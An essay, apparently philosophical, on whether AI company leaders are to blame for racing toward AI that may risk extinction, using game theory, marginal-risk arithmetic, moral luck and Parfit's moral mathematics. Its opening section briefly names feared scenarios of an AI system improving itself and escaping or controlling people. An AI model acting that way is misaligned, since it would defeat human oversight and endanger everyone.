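# Are AI company leaders to blame for adding to a catastrophic risk that no one of them could stop alone?

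## The defence that no company can stop alone

The collective-action defence is the claim that the leader of an AI company is not to blame, or is less to blame, for adding to a catastrophic risk, because no single company can end the race to build more powerful AI. It concerns a small group of executives, mainly Sam Altman of OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Dario Amodei of Anthropic (the maker of Claude), Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI. Their companies compete to train the most capable general-purpose AI systems. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis continue to build AI although all three have publicly endorsed the view that it carries a risk of human extinction.

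ABC News' *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026) divides the feared catastrophes into two broad groups. In the first, an AI system improves itself beyond human ability and ends up controlling people. In the second, a hostile state or criminal group uses AI to do great harm, for instance by creating and spreading a disease. Experts disagree about how likely either is. Blame can be assessed without settling that disagreement, because only a leader who thinks the risk is serious needs the collective-action defence. A leader who thinks it negligible would say instead that there is nothing to answer for.

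### Warnings and reasons for going on

The best-known warning is the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, published on 30 May 2023, according to DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023). It says that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. Besides Altman, Amodei and Hassabis, the signatories include Mustafa Suleyman, who then ran Inflection AI; Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind; and two co-founders of xAI.

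Leaders have been more reluctant than their staff to put a number on the risk. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who heads alignment science at Anthropic (research on making AI systems act as people intend), put the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade above 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). He wrote this in the week that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned and accused the two companies of gambling with people's lives. When a CNN interviewer then asked Amodei for a percentage, he declined to settle on one. According to The Tribune's *Chance that things go wrong*, he said he used to give a single overall probability but now prefers to distinguish the right paths, where the chance of disaster is very low, from the wrong ones, where it could be higher than 10%.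 Umoh's *AI leaders are warning the race is dangerous* reported the same week that Altman has granted that AI could escape human control.

Nobody has good data behind any of these figures. *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) makes that complaint about the industry's habit of quoting a "p(doom)", the supposed probability that AI will wipe out humanity. *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, in International Business Times, reports that Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of the field, told the BBC that 10% within a decade did not seem unreasonable, but that nobody knows how to estimate it. The complaint is fair, but it does little for a leader's defence. People can act badly in the face of a danger they cannot measure, and according to Amodei's own answer, the size of this danger depends on how the companies behave.

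A psychologist writing in the Indian magazine Down To Earth found three reasons for continuing to develop AI: the benefits outweigh the risks, nobody can learn to make a dangerous system safe without building it, and someone else will build it anyway, so the responsible company should get there first. Amodei has given versions of the first and third. He said in CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* that a complete ban would forgo medical cures and that "this technology will be built in other countries, including authoritarian countries." He told CNN that going too slow would put the wrong people in charge. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, reported that Amodei had taken a similar line in *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026. The blogger thezvi, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, read that essay as a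 commitment to racing on the ground that others will go ahead regardless.

The collective-action defence is only the argument that rivals would continue if one company stopped. The benefits of AI, and the need to build it in order to study it, concern whether the technology is worth its risks, and would be reasons to continue even if there were only one AI company.

### Four claims inside the defence

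"Someone else will get there anyway" runs together several thoughts, and each can fail in its own way.

- The no-difference argument: if my company stopped, the others would carry on and the outcome would be the same, and an act cannot be wrong if the outcome would have been the same without it.
- The lesser-evil claim: if my company stopped, a more careless rival would take its place at the front, so taking part is right.
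- The cost claim: unilateral restraint (one company's slowing, pausing or stopping without an assurance that others will do the same) would cost the company more than anyone can fairly demand.
- The joint-action claim: only all the companies together, or governments, can end the race, so the duty to end it falls on them and not on any single leader.

A leader cannot hold both the no-difference argument and the lesser-evil claim at once, because if stopping lets in someone worse, it changes something. The leader can hold them only as alternatives. Either the replacement would be as careful and nothing would change, or the replacement would be less careful and things would get worse. Both alternatives assume replacement, meaning that if one agent doesn't act, another will step in and do what the first would have done. This is a factual assumption, and it leaves out the possibility that one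 company's exit would make the outcome somewhat better, for example because the remaining companies would have one fewer competitor and would take more time over testing.

A company can claim that holding back alone would hurt it and still admit that restraint would help. A writer in the Financial Express argued that if OpenAI held back a model for six more months of safety testing while Anthropic and Google continued at full speed, it could lose its lead. The same writer noted that no company wants to be the only cautious one, even though all of them may prefer a more cautious industry. Quartz reported that Amodei has called the trillions of dollars at stake a "trap", but countered that he was describing a gold rush he is helping to lead.

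The evidence for the joint-action claim is mostly what the leaders themselves ask for. When CBS News asked Amodei how much personal responsibility he felt, he said that it had always been strange for a private company to build this technology, that this made him uncomfortable, and that he would welcome some joint governance by democratically elected governments. Compton and Lachter (2026) reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs warn AI could threaten humanity without safeguards* that he and Altman urged world leaders on 23 September 2026 to work together on governing AI. The limits Amodei proposed in an essay earlier that month also depend on coordination across the industry. Yet in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he likens political institutions to a tree-creature from *The Lord of the Rings* that needs a whole day to say hello. A leader who expects governments to be that slow cannot fulfil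 the duty just by handing it to them. Even if no company can end the race alone, each may still be able to speed it up or slow it down, and the claim does not address what a leader owes in the meantime.

### Two kinds of trap

In a collective-action trap, each party does what seems best or safest given what the others do, and all end up worse off than if all had held back. Game theorists, who study choices whose results depend on what other people choose, distinguish two forms, and the difference matters a good deal for the defence.

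Suppose there are two companies, A and B, and each can either hold back or race. The numbers rank the results from 4 (best) to 1 (worst). In each cell A's number comes first. In a prisoner's dilemma the ranking looks like this:

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 1 by holding back. So racing is better for A whatever B does. B reasons the same way, so both race and get 2, when they could have had 3 each by holding back.

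In an assurance game (also known as a stag hunt) each company likes joint restraint better than winning alone:

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| A races | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Now if B holds back, A does best to hold back too, because A ranks that outcome 4 and racing 3. If B races, A still does best to race. A's best choice therefore depends on what it expects B to do. If p is the probability that B will hold back, and we treat the ranks as amounts, holding back is worth 4p + 1(1 − p) to A and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p). Holding back is worth more when p is greater than one half. By the same calculation, racing is worth more at every value of p in the prisoner's dilemma.

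The fear that everyone dies can turn the prisoner's dilemma into the assurance game, because winning the race is worth nothing to a company if its people are dead. In an invented example, joint restraint is worth 100 to each company and carries no risk. A company that gets ahead of its rival would have 105, a company that falls behind would have 90, and a catastrophe leaves everyone with 0. If one company's racing brings a 10% chance of catastrophe, racing alone is worth 0.9 × 105 = 94.5. That is less than 100, so a company that trusts its rival to hold back will hold back too. If the chance were only 2%, racing alone would be worth 102.9 and the game would be a prisoner's dilemma again. The game changes at a little under 5%. The relevant quantity is the marginal risk, which is the probability of catastrophe if a company races minus the probability if it does not. Hubinger's figure of more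 than 10% covers AI as a whole, so it cannot simply be used as the risk from one company's racing.

The trap remains in the assurance game. Suppose the risk is 12% when both companies race. If B races, A gets 0.88 × 100 = 88 by racing and 0.9 × 90 = 81 by holding back, so A races too. A should hold back only if it thinks B is more than 56% likely to do so. But if A's joining the race raised the risk above 19%, racing would be worth less than 81 to A. A would then do better to hold back even if B raced, so it could not use the trap as a defence.

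All of this assumes that a leader thinks his own racing is about as dangerous as his rival's. If he thinks his rival's is much more dangerous, fear of extinction can push him to speed up. A leader who puts the risk at 2% if he leads and 20% if his rival leads has a strong reason to race. If the rival believes the reverse, fear will make both go faster. Amodei's worry about the wrong people being in charge is a belief of this sort.

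What a leader can honestly say in his defence depends on which game he is in. If the payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma capture everything he cares about, he would race even if every rival stopped, so their racing is not really his reason. In an assurance game, he can truthfully say that he would stop if the others did. A public wish for a joint slowdown doesn't show which game he is in, because he would prefer joint restraint to joint racing in both. His conduct after the others had held back would show it, but nobody has been able to observe that so far. The remedies also differ. Credible information about what the others are doing can be enough in an assurance game, while a prisoner's dilemma needs penalties.

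### An analysis from 2019

People inside the industry described this problem long before the warnings of 2026. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), all writing under OpenAI's name, argued that competition could push AI companies to spend less on safety than they themselves would like. If one company cuts its safety work to move faster, it improves its expected place in the race and worsens everyone else's, so the others cut theirs to catch up. If all do it, they end up in roughly the same order as before, but with riskier systems. The winner could be barely better off for having won. They noted that a company might even win with a system it considered worse than no system at all, though only if it thought a rival's victory would be worse still.

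Their definition of a collective-action problem covers the games in both tables. An older definition required each party to gain by not cooperating "regardless of what others do", as in the prisoner's dilemma. They replaced that phrase with "given what we expect others will do", so their definition also includes the assurance game.

They then asked when a company would find it rational to cooperate, meaning to keep up an acceptable level of safety work. Let a be the value of cooperating when the rival does too, b of cooperating alone, c of defecting against a cooperator and d of joint defection. With p again as the probability that the rival cooperates, cooperation is rational if

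p·a + (1 − p)·b > p·c + (1 − p)·d.

Cooperation is therefore easier when trust is higher (higher p), the shared gain from cooperation is larger (higher a), the loss from being the only one to cooperate is smaller (higher b), the advantage from cheating is smaller (lower c), and the result when everybody cheats is worse (lower d). Close competition at the front makes cooperation harder because it increases the advantage from cheating and reduces trust. A prize far bigger than the reward for coming second also makes it harder, as does disagreement about the risks, since the cautious company expects the incautious one to press ahead.

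Other industries face some of these pressures without a collapse in safety. Askell and colleagues gave the example of pharmaceuticals, where regulation, liability and customers make unsafe products expensive for the firms that sell them. They expected these protections to be weaker in AI because buyers cannot easily judge the safety of a complex model, much of the harm would fall on people who never bought it, and a company cannot pay out more than it owns, so it may give too little weight to the very worst outcomes. A company that counts only money can lose no more than its own value in a catastrophe and so may face a prisoner's dilemma, while its leader, who would also lose his life and everyone he knows, faces an assurance game. Askell and colleagues treated companies as pure profit-seekers only as a worst case, which they did not find plausible, and they warned that thinking of companies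 this way can help make it true.

As a way out of the dilemma, they pointed to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an American industry body that inspects nuclear plants, and contrasted it with a less successful scheme in the chemicals industry. The nuclear body may work better because it is backed by a government regulator that can impose penalties. Repeated dealings also help, because a company that cheats can expect retaliation later, which can make the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma resemble those of an assurance game. Very rapid progress in AI would weaken this effect, because there might be only one round. Common knowledge of a shared concern can also get cooperation started, and the Center for AI Safety gave creating such knowledge as one aim of its 2023 statement, though a company can know that a rival is worried without knowing that the rival will hold back.

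The 2019 analysis assumed at least a moderate advantage to being first and left open whether a race would turn into a trap. Later events mostly fit the pessimistic version. *If AI has a one-in-five chance of destroying us*, an opinion piece in The Business Times, reports that nine of the 12 leading AI companies set thresholds for caution and then moved them as competition grew, though it makes the claim only briefly. According to the 2019 analysis, leaders have some influence over how hard the trap is to escape, which matters in judging their blame. A company can be more or less open about its plans and can make promises that outsiders can check. In 2018, OpenAI pledged to "stop competing with and start assisting" a careful rival that came close to building human-level AI first.

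### Wrongness, blame, justification and excuse

An act is wrong if the person ought not to have done it. The person is blameworthy if others could fairly resent or reproach them for it. The two often go together, but a person can do something wrong without deserving blame. A justification is a reason that makes an act permissible, while an excuse removes or reduces the blame for an act that is still wrong.

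Suppose Anna promises to collect a friend's son from school and does not turn up. If she stopped to help someone hurt in a road accident, she has a justification, because she did the right thing even though the boy had to wait. If a concussion that morning made her forget, she has an excuse. She should have been there, but nobody would blame her. If she forgot because she had slept badly, she has only a partial excuse. If she stayed away to see the end of a football match, she has neither a justification nor an excuse.

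Philosophers usually say a person is to blame only if three conditions hold. The person knew, or should have known, what they were doing and what might come of it. They had control, meaning a reasonable chance to act otherwise. And they were connected to the harm or the risk, either by helping to cause it or by taking part in what a group did.

Knowledge is the easiest of these conditions to settle for the heads of the leading AI companies. Someone who signed the 2023 statement cannot say that the danger never occurred to him. Amodei told CBS News that he had not fully appreciated what such fast progress would be like. That may reduce his blame for earlier choices, but hardly for what he does after saying it. The control condition is only partly met. A chief executive has a large say over what his own company trains and releases but very little over what other companies do, and it is easy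 to confuse being unable to stop the race with being unable to leave it. The link is the most disputed condition, because the no-difference argument is directed against it.

The four claims would also establish different things. The no-difference argument and the lesser-evil claim are meant as justifications. If either succeeds, building the systems is permissible and nobody is to blame for it. The cost claim can serve as a justification (nobody has to bear a loss that large) or as an excuse (the choice was wrong, but most people would have made it under such pressure). As an excuse, it resembles duress, the plea of someone who does wrong under a threat. The joint-action claim assigns a duty to a group, which by itself neither justifies nor excuses what an individual leader does. It protects him only if he also has no separate duty to limit his own contribution.

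Three verdicts are possible. The trap removes a leader's blame if it justifies what he does or excuses it completely. It reduces the blame if his conduct is still wrong but the pressure, or the small size of his contribution, counts partly in his favour. If none of the four claims holds for him, he is as much to blame as he would be if his company were the only one. The verdict can differ between leaders and between one leader's actions. A leader might have a good excuse for training the next model but none for lobbying against a rule that would also have bound his rivals.

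## What it is to add to a shared risk

None of the catastrophes that AI leaders warn about has happened, so if a leader is to blame today, it is for exposing people to a danger that may never cause harm. This is an ordinary kind of blame. A man who drives home drunk has done something wrong even if he hurts no one. It is harder to say whether he would deserve more blame if he had killed someone, and how much responsibility each person bears for a danger that several people create together.

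### Blame before any harm

Two drivers drink the same amount, take the same road and swerve on to the pavement at the same spot. One kills a child who happens to be walking there, while the other hits nobody and gets home. *Moral Luck* (Nagel, 1979) uses a case much like this to show a conflict in how people judge one another. Most of us would condemn the first driver far more harshly than the second, and so would a court. Yet the two were equally reckless, and neither had any control over whether a child would be there. It is called moral luck when we still judge a person for some aspect of what he did even though it depended on factors beyond his control.

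The harsher verdict conflicts with the Control Principle, the rule that people are open to moral judgement only to the extent that what we judge them for depends on factors under their control (*Moral Luck*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2004, revised 2025). The philosopher Michael Zimmerman keeps the principle by separating the scope of responsibility from its degree. On his view, the driver who killed is responsible for more things, including a death, but is no more blameworthy than the other driver. David Enoch gives the example of a basketball coach who must choose a player for the last shot. We can judge how well she chose, given what she knew, whether or not the ball goes in. Michael Otsuka disagrees with both. He thinks that someone who freely takes a risk he could have declined is more to blame if it ends badly.

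Experiments by Kneer and Machery lend some support to Zimmerman's side, at least as an account of what ordinary people think. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, participants who compared two stories that differed only in their outcome tended to blame both agents equally. Participants who read a single story blamed the agent more if harm resulted, but almost entirely because they thought the agent had been more negligent. People seem to infer carelessness from accidents, and if they also infer care from a lack of accidents, as they may, AI companies would seem more careful than they are for as long as nothing goes badly wrong.

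This dispute has limited bearing on whether a leader who is taking the risk now is to blame, because Zimmerman, Enoch and Otsuka can all agree that the driver who got home did something blameworthy. They disagree about whether a death would have added to the driver's blame.

A leader might also expect people to forgive the gamble if AI ends up curing diseases. Bernard Williams, who introduced the term "moral luck", discussed a painter he called Gauguin, who leaves his family for his art without knowing whether he will succeed. Williams held that only success could justify the choice, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck*. But he was writing about whether the choice was rational, and a rational choice can still wrong other people. Nagel thought that results sometimes affect the moral verdict, but that some things are "so risky, that no results can make them all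 right."

Any blame for risking extinction has to come beforehand, for the risk itself, because nobody would be left to blame anyone afterwards. A leader might still have been blameworthy, but no one could resent him, demand an explanation or punish him. If blame had to wait for the harm, a leader whose system killed a thousand people would face it, but one whose system killed everybody would not. Nagel thought we could judge an act before knowing its result. In his example, someone who has left a baby in a running bath knows, while still on the stairs, that he has done something awful if the baby has drowned and has merely been careless if it has not.

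Whether someone was reckless depends on what they had reason to believe when they acted. The Swedish mathematician Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, gives a historical case. Before the first nuclear test, in July 1945, physicists on the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build the bomb, worried that an explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. Three of them studied this and thought it very unlikely, but they still wrote in their report that further work was "highly desirable". The test went ahead anyway. We now know that the atmosphere could not have caught fire, so in one sense there was never any risk, but the people in charge did not know that.

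### How much one company adds

A leader's marginal risk is P(catastrophe if he acts) − P(catastrophe if he does not), judged on the evidence he has. Subtracting the second term leaves out the risk that other companies create. Suppose three companies each build a system with a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe, and these chances are independent, so one system's failure makes the others no more or less likely to fail. The probability that all three systems are safe is 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98, or about 0.941, so the joint risk is about 5.9%. If one company stops, the risk from the remaining two is 1 − 0.98 × 0.98, or just under 4.0%. Each company therefore adds about 1.9 percentage points.

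If each system instead has a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe, the joint risk is 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 87.5%. With only two companies it would be 75%, so each company adds 12.5 points. That is a lot, but only a quarter of the 50 points it would add if it were alone. In the 2% case, each company adds nearly its full 2%. All these numbers are illustrations, since nobody knows the real ones.

If my system has probability r of causing a catastrophe, everyone else's systems together have probability q, and the two are independent, my system adds r(1 − q) to the total risk. It makes a difference only if no other system would have caused the catastrophe, which has probability 1 − q. So my system adds less risk when the others are more dangerous.

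| My company's own risk | Risk from each of two rivals | Joint risk | What my company adds | An equal third of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2% | 5.9% | 1.9 points | 2.0 points |
| 2% | 50% | 75.5% | 0.5 points | 25.2 points |
| 50% | 50% | 87.5% | 12.5 points | 29.2 points |
| 90% | 90% | 99.9% | 0.9 points | 33.3 points |

A small addition can still be grave, since adding half a percentage point to the risk that eight billion people die amounts to 40 million expected deaths. But marginal risk gives strange results as a measure of blame. If three companies are each independently 90% likely to cause a catastrophe, each adds 0.9 points to the total risk, less than half of what each would add if all three were at 2%. If blame rose and fell with marginal risk, the leader of a 90% company would be less to blame than the leader of a 2% company as long as his rivals were as reckless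 as he was, which is very hard to believe.

Marginal risks also add up to less than the total risk. In the 50% case they come to 37.5 points out of 87.5. The other 50 points are the probability that at least two of the systems would each have caused a catastrophe, so that no company could have prevented it by stopping alone. Such a catastrophe is overdetermined, like the death in the British philosopher Derek Parfit's case of two people who shoot the same victim at once, when either shot would have killed him.

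Equal shares of the total risk do add up to the total. When the risks are small, an equal share hardly differs from marginal risk, but in the 50% case it is more than twice as large. It is a poor guide to what a leader should do, because stopping would not remove 29.2 points of risk. It is also unfair to a careful company among reckless ones. A company at 2% with two rivals at 50% would be assigned about 25 points, although its own system could never account for more than 2. Marginal risk measures what stopping would achieve. For blame, the company's own risk (the 2% or 50% it would create if it were alone) looks like a better starting point than either an equal share or marginal risk.

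The Control Principle seems to support this. A leader cannot control how dangerous a rival's system is, just as the driver could not control who was on the pavement. But the driver did not know about the child, while the leader has a fair idea of what his rivals are doing, and a known circumstance can change what it is right to do. A surgeon may offer a dying patient an operation that would be reckless on a healthy one, even though she cannot control who is ill. So a leader can reasonably take his rivals' recklessness into account when he decides, although it does not make his own system any safer.

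Philosophers have debated a similar question using two pairs of assassins. In one pair, either bullet would have killed the victim, and in the other it took both. Sara Bernstein and Carolina Sartorio hold that the size of a person's causal contribution can affect how blameworthy he is, which makes blame depend partly on how many other people took part. But theories of causation disagree about which pair contributes more, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. Matthew Talbert replies that we don't need a theory of causation to know how blameworthy an assassin is, and concludes that neither the causal contribution nor the outcome affects the degree of blame. His argument is about results, so someone could accept it and still think it matters how much difference a leader expected to make.

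Independence is a doubtful assumption for AI. If all three companies used the same method, and one flaw in it would cause disaster whoever built the system, their joint risk would be 2%, the same as each company's own, and one company's stopping would not reduce it. Competition can make a company's contribution larger than its own risk. If one company's exit let the other two slow down and cut their independent risks from 2% to 1.5% each, the joint risk would fall from 5.9% to 3.0%, so the company had been adding 2.9 points. But if a new company took its place, the exit might achieve nothing.

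### The taxi and the Faust parameter

A leader also needs some idea of how much risk anyone may impose. Häggström imagines a taxi ride in which you are in the back seat with your two closest relatives when a bridge ahead begins to lift. The driver asks whether he should try to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% risk of a crash that kills everyone in the car. Any sane passenger would decline. Häggström compares the driver with Altman, who in August 2025 was about to release the model GPT-5, and points out three differences. Nobody has a reliable probability for an AI disaster, there is far more good to gain and eight billion lives to lose, and the driver asked the people he would put at risk, while Altman did not. He thinks all three make Altman's duty of restraint stronger than the driver's.

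Häggström is surely right that people should be asked before they are put at risk. The lack of a known probability helps his case only if the burden of proof falls on those who impose the risk, and he argues that it does: developers should show that a model is safe before they release it. His comparison of the stakes looks weak, though. Each person has one life to lose, as in his taxi example, but may gain much more than five minutes. Someone with 40 years left who accepts a 1% chance of immediate death loses 0.4 years on average, or about five months. If AI medicine extended her life by more than that, the risk might be worth it to her. This calculation leaves out all the generations who would never be born, and counting them would weigh heavily against taking the risk. Häggström has some sympathy with that argument but prefers not to rely on it, since he thinks the people alive now are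 reason enough.

The taxi driver also has no competitors, whereas AI leaders can say that someone else will take the risk if they don't. Häggström treats this as one possible explanation of their conduct and adds that an explanation is not automatically an excuse. The world survived the release of GPT-5, but that does little to excuse Altman, because the driver who jumps the bridge also lands safely 99 times out of 100.

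No sensible rule could require zero risk. As Häggström notes, even crossing a street carries a minute chance of setting off a chain of events that ends in global catastrophe. A one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone already means 8,000 expected deaths, though he is wary of basing a moral verdict on a tiny probability multiplied by an enormous loss. In *Should GPT exist?*, a blog post from February 2023, Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist then working on safety at OpenAI, defined a person's "Faust parameter" as the highest probability of existential catastrophe they would accept in exchange for everyone learning the answers to humanity's greatest questions. He wrote that his own "might be as high as 0.02". Häggström borrows the term but uses it more broadly, for the highest risk of extinction at which a person would let AI development continue. He does not give his own figure, but he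 puts the present risk at a double-digit percentage and says that this is far above what he would accept.

A limit on the total risk from AI is very different from a limit on the risk from each new model. If Altman may take a 2% risk with GPT-5, he may presumably take another with GPT-6, and Anthropic and Google may do the same with their models. Häggström warns that after a few dozen releases, humanity would more likely be extinct than alive. The probability of surviving n independent releases at 2% each is 0.98ⁿ, which first drops below one half at n = 35 (about 0.493). For the total risk from 35 releases to stay at 2%, each release could carry a risk of only about 0.06%, or roughly one in 1,700.

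This argument also assumes that the risks of the releases are independent. If the danger came from a flaw common to all the models, a series of safe releases would be evidence against it. But companies build new models to do things that the old ones could not, so the safety of weaker models is limited evidence about stronger ones. Past dangers don't reduce a leader's marginal risk either. A rival's dangerous system may make his own redundant as a cause of disaster if the two exist at the same time, but a release that the world has already survived cannot. Once 34 releases have passed safely, the 35th adds its full 2 points, leaving aside any that come later.

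### Consent and large benefits

In medicine, a doctor needs a patient's informed consent before exposing her to a serious risk. Altman, too, seems to need the consent of the people whose lives he puts at risk. Häggström reports that the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson found a problem with extending this idea to engineering projects that affect large numbers of people. Giving everyone a veto would let one person stop a railway or a dam, which would make nearly all large projects impossible. But anyone without a veto bears a risk they could not opt out of, and Hansson thinks it is then wrong to speak of informed consent.

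Häggström concludes that the medical standard does not suit projects of this size, but he doesn't think the companies are therefore free to go ahead. He asks for collective consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters are well informed about it. No such elections had taken place when he wrote, and he cites polls suggesting that most people in the West would like the race to slow down. Democracies settle many other public risks through elections in roughly this way, but the leading AI companies are mostly American, and American voters cannot consent on behalf of everyone else.

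Aaronson answered the question of who gave OpenAI the right to release its models by asking who gave earlier entrepreneurs the right to bring in the printing press, cars or the internet. That is a fair reply to someone who objects to upheaval as such, but a poor one for a leader who believes his product might kill everybody, since the early printers did not believe that about the press. Aaronson argues more convincingly that refusing a technology can also do harm. Campaigners against nuclear power in the 1970s and 1980s were certain that they were making the world safer. In his view, they forced it to rely more on fossil fuels and so helped to cause the climate crisis, a risk that nobody asked the public to consent to either.

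Aaronson explained in *Why am I not terrified of AI?* that his 2% was the risk he might accept, not a forecast, as some readers had thought. He then did make a forecast, giving a probability of around 2% that the AI race would play a central part in human extinction, and a similar or perhaps higher probability that it would play a central part in saving humanity. If "saving" means preventing an extinction that would otherwise have happened, the marginal risk of the race as a whole is about zero, or even negative. He favoured going ahead, with extreme caution.

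Large benefits can justify imposing some risk on people who have not agreed to it; otherwise hardly anyone could build a power station. But a leader cannot use Aaronson's figures to justify the risk if he does not believe them. According to Häggström, Amodei put the risk at 10 to 25% in 2023, at least five times the level Aaronson was prepared to accept.

The benefits also justify only as much risk as is needed to obtain them. If the same cures could arrive a few years later with much less danger, the choice is between AI now and AI later, and most of the benefits come either way. People will die waiting for the cures if AI is delayed, but large sacrifices for safety can still be worthwhile. In the economic model of a conference paper, *Reducing A.I.'s Existential Risk*, spending at least 1% of GDP a year on reducing the danger makes sense in most scenarios, even if the welfare of future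 generations is given no weight. A leader who appeals to the benefits therefore has to show that he could not reasonably have pursued them more safely. How safely he can pursue them depends partly on what his rivals would do if he slowed down.

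## Parfit's harmless torturers and acts that make no difference

According to the no-difference argument, a leader does nothing wrong by adding to the risk if the outcome would be the same without him. Parfit (1984) attacked this kind of reasoning in "Five Mistakes in Moral Mathematics", a chapter of *Reasons and Persons*. The mistakes are ways of miscounting the effects of one person's acts when others also act. He later decided that he had been wrong to call one of them a mistake.

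### The miners and the lift

Parfit uses a rescue case to test what he calls the share-of-the-total view, which credits each member of a group with an equal share of whatever the group achieves. Rising water has trapped a hundred miners, and a lift will bring them all up if four people stand on a platform to weigh it down. Four people will do so whether or not a fifth, Ruth, joins them. Ruth could instead go elsewhere and save ten other people by herself. If she joins the four, five people save a hundred and her share is 20. On this view, she should join because 20 is more than ten, but if she does, the ten die and no additional miners are saved.

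A defender of the view could subtract whatever Ruth's joining takes from the others' shares. Each of the other four would have a share of 25 without her and has 20 with her, so she reduces their shares by 20 in total. Her net share is zero, and she should go and save the ten. But this repair fails in a second case, where Ruth is one of only four people available, the lift needs all four, and she could save 50 people elsewhere. Her share of the hundred is 25, which is less than 50, so the view implies that she should leave. Yet if she leaves, a hundred people die, and if she stays, only 50 do. To conclude that she should stay, she must also count the 75 lives that she enables the other three to save. Her total is then a hundred, and so is everyone else's, so the view no longer divides the lives saved among the rescuers.

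So Parfit compares outcomes instead of dividing the harm into shares. In his sense, an act harms people only if they end up worse off than they would have been had the agent acted differently. Marginal risk is this comparative test applied to danger, and a leader's contribution is not always small by that measure. If a catastrophe needed the work of all the leading companies, each leader would be adding the whole risk, because the catastrophe could not happen without their company's work.

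### Two gunmen and the smallest group

In the overdetermination case mentioned earlier, X and Y shoot a man at the same moment, and either bullet alone would have killed him. By the comparative test, neither harmed him. If an act can be wrong only because of its own effects, then neither did wrong, which is absurd.

Parfit kept the comparative test and added a principle for such cases. An act that harms no one may still be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people. X and Y each acted wrongly because together they killed the man.

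The principle needs a rule for deciding who is in the group. The man would also have lived if X, Y and the dancer Fred Astaire had all acted differently, but Astaire had nothing to do with the man's death. Parfit therefore defined the group as the smallest one for which the harm would not have happened if all its members had acted differently. In this case, the group is X and Y.

Parfit tested the rule on two cases in which X tricks a man into drinking a poison that will kill him painfully within minutes, and Y kills him painlessly before it takes effect. In the first case, Y would have killed the man anyway. The man would have lived only if both X and Y had acted differently, so both belong to the group that harms him. In the second, Y kills the man because he is already doomed and because killing him will save someone else's life. Y would have left him alone if X had not used the poison,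 so the smallest group is X alone, and Y does the right thing.

The rule doesn't always identify a single group. Suppose five people stand on the miners' platform when four would be enough. The miners would have drowned if any two had stayed away, and there are ten such pairs. Parfit acknowledged this and added that someone who believes a group of helpers is already large enough has no moral reason to join it. Whether someone has a reason to help therefore depends on what they know at the time. Someone who brings a pint of water for thirsty men when the water-cart is already full has no reason to pour it in, but those who filled the cart without expecting her acted as they should have.

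### A thousand torturers

In what Parfit calls the Bad Old Days, each of a thousand torturers has one victim, who starts the day in mild pain. The torturer turns a switch on the victim's machine a thousand times. The victim can't notice the effect of any single turn, but by the end he is in agony. Later, the torturers become the Harmless Torturers, and each presses a button that turns the switch once on all thousand machines. The victims suffer exactly as before, but no torturer makes any victim's pain noticeably worse. Parfit thinks each torturer acts just as wrongly as he did in the Bad Old Days.

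There are two ways to explain why each torturer acts wrongly. If pain can get worse by an amount too small to notice, each torturer adds a little to the suffering of a thousand people, and in total causes as much suffering as when he tortured one person all day. The other explanation is that he knowingly belongs to a group who together inflict agony, whatever his own button press did.

In 1984 Parfit believed that unnoticed harms exist, but he thought it safer to rely on what the group does. His reason was a case in which only one torturer comes to work one morning. Natural causes have already put the victims in as much pain as 500 turns of the switch would, and he presses his button once. Parfit was inclined to think this wrong, but he knew many people who disagreed. If they are right, a torturer's own effect on his victims can't be what makes his act wrong on a day when all the torturers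 come, because that effect is the same on both days.

### Can a harm be too small to notice?

Parfit concluded that pain can get worse without the sufferer noticing, since people make small mistakes about their own experiences. If it could not, a victim would be no worse off after one turn of the switch than before it, no worse off after two turns than after one, and so on up to a thousand. It would seem to follow that he is no worse off after a thousand turns than at the start, which is false. One could avoid this result by denying that "no worse than" carries over from each step to the next, but that would not help the torturers, because it means admitting that a series of acts can make someone's pain much worse even though none of them does so alone. Shelly Kagan later argued that at least one of the turns must make a difference that the victim would report.

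Shrader-Frechette (1987), in *Parfit and Mistakes in Moral Mathematics*, agreed that such acts can be wrong but thought Parfit's examples had misled him. Harm in real life is often painless. A chemical, for example, can damage someone's cells without hurting. She proposed treating an increase in risk as itself a harm. Each turn of the switch brings the victim closer to feeling something, so each torturer has an effect on him that could in principle be measured. When she put the idea to Parfit in 1985, he objected that it would mean giving up the step-by-step comparison of pains. She replied that little would be lost, because such comparisons are in doubt only for a few words such as "painful" and "red".

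Her proposal suits AI well because we don't need to ask whether a person can feel a rise of one percentage point in the chance of being killed. But it does not solve the gunmen's case. If other companies have already made a catastrophe certain, one more company cannot raise its probability.

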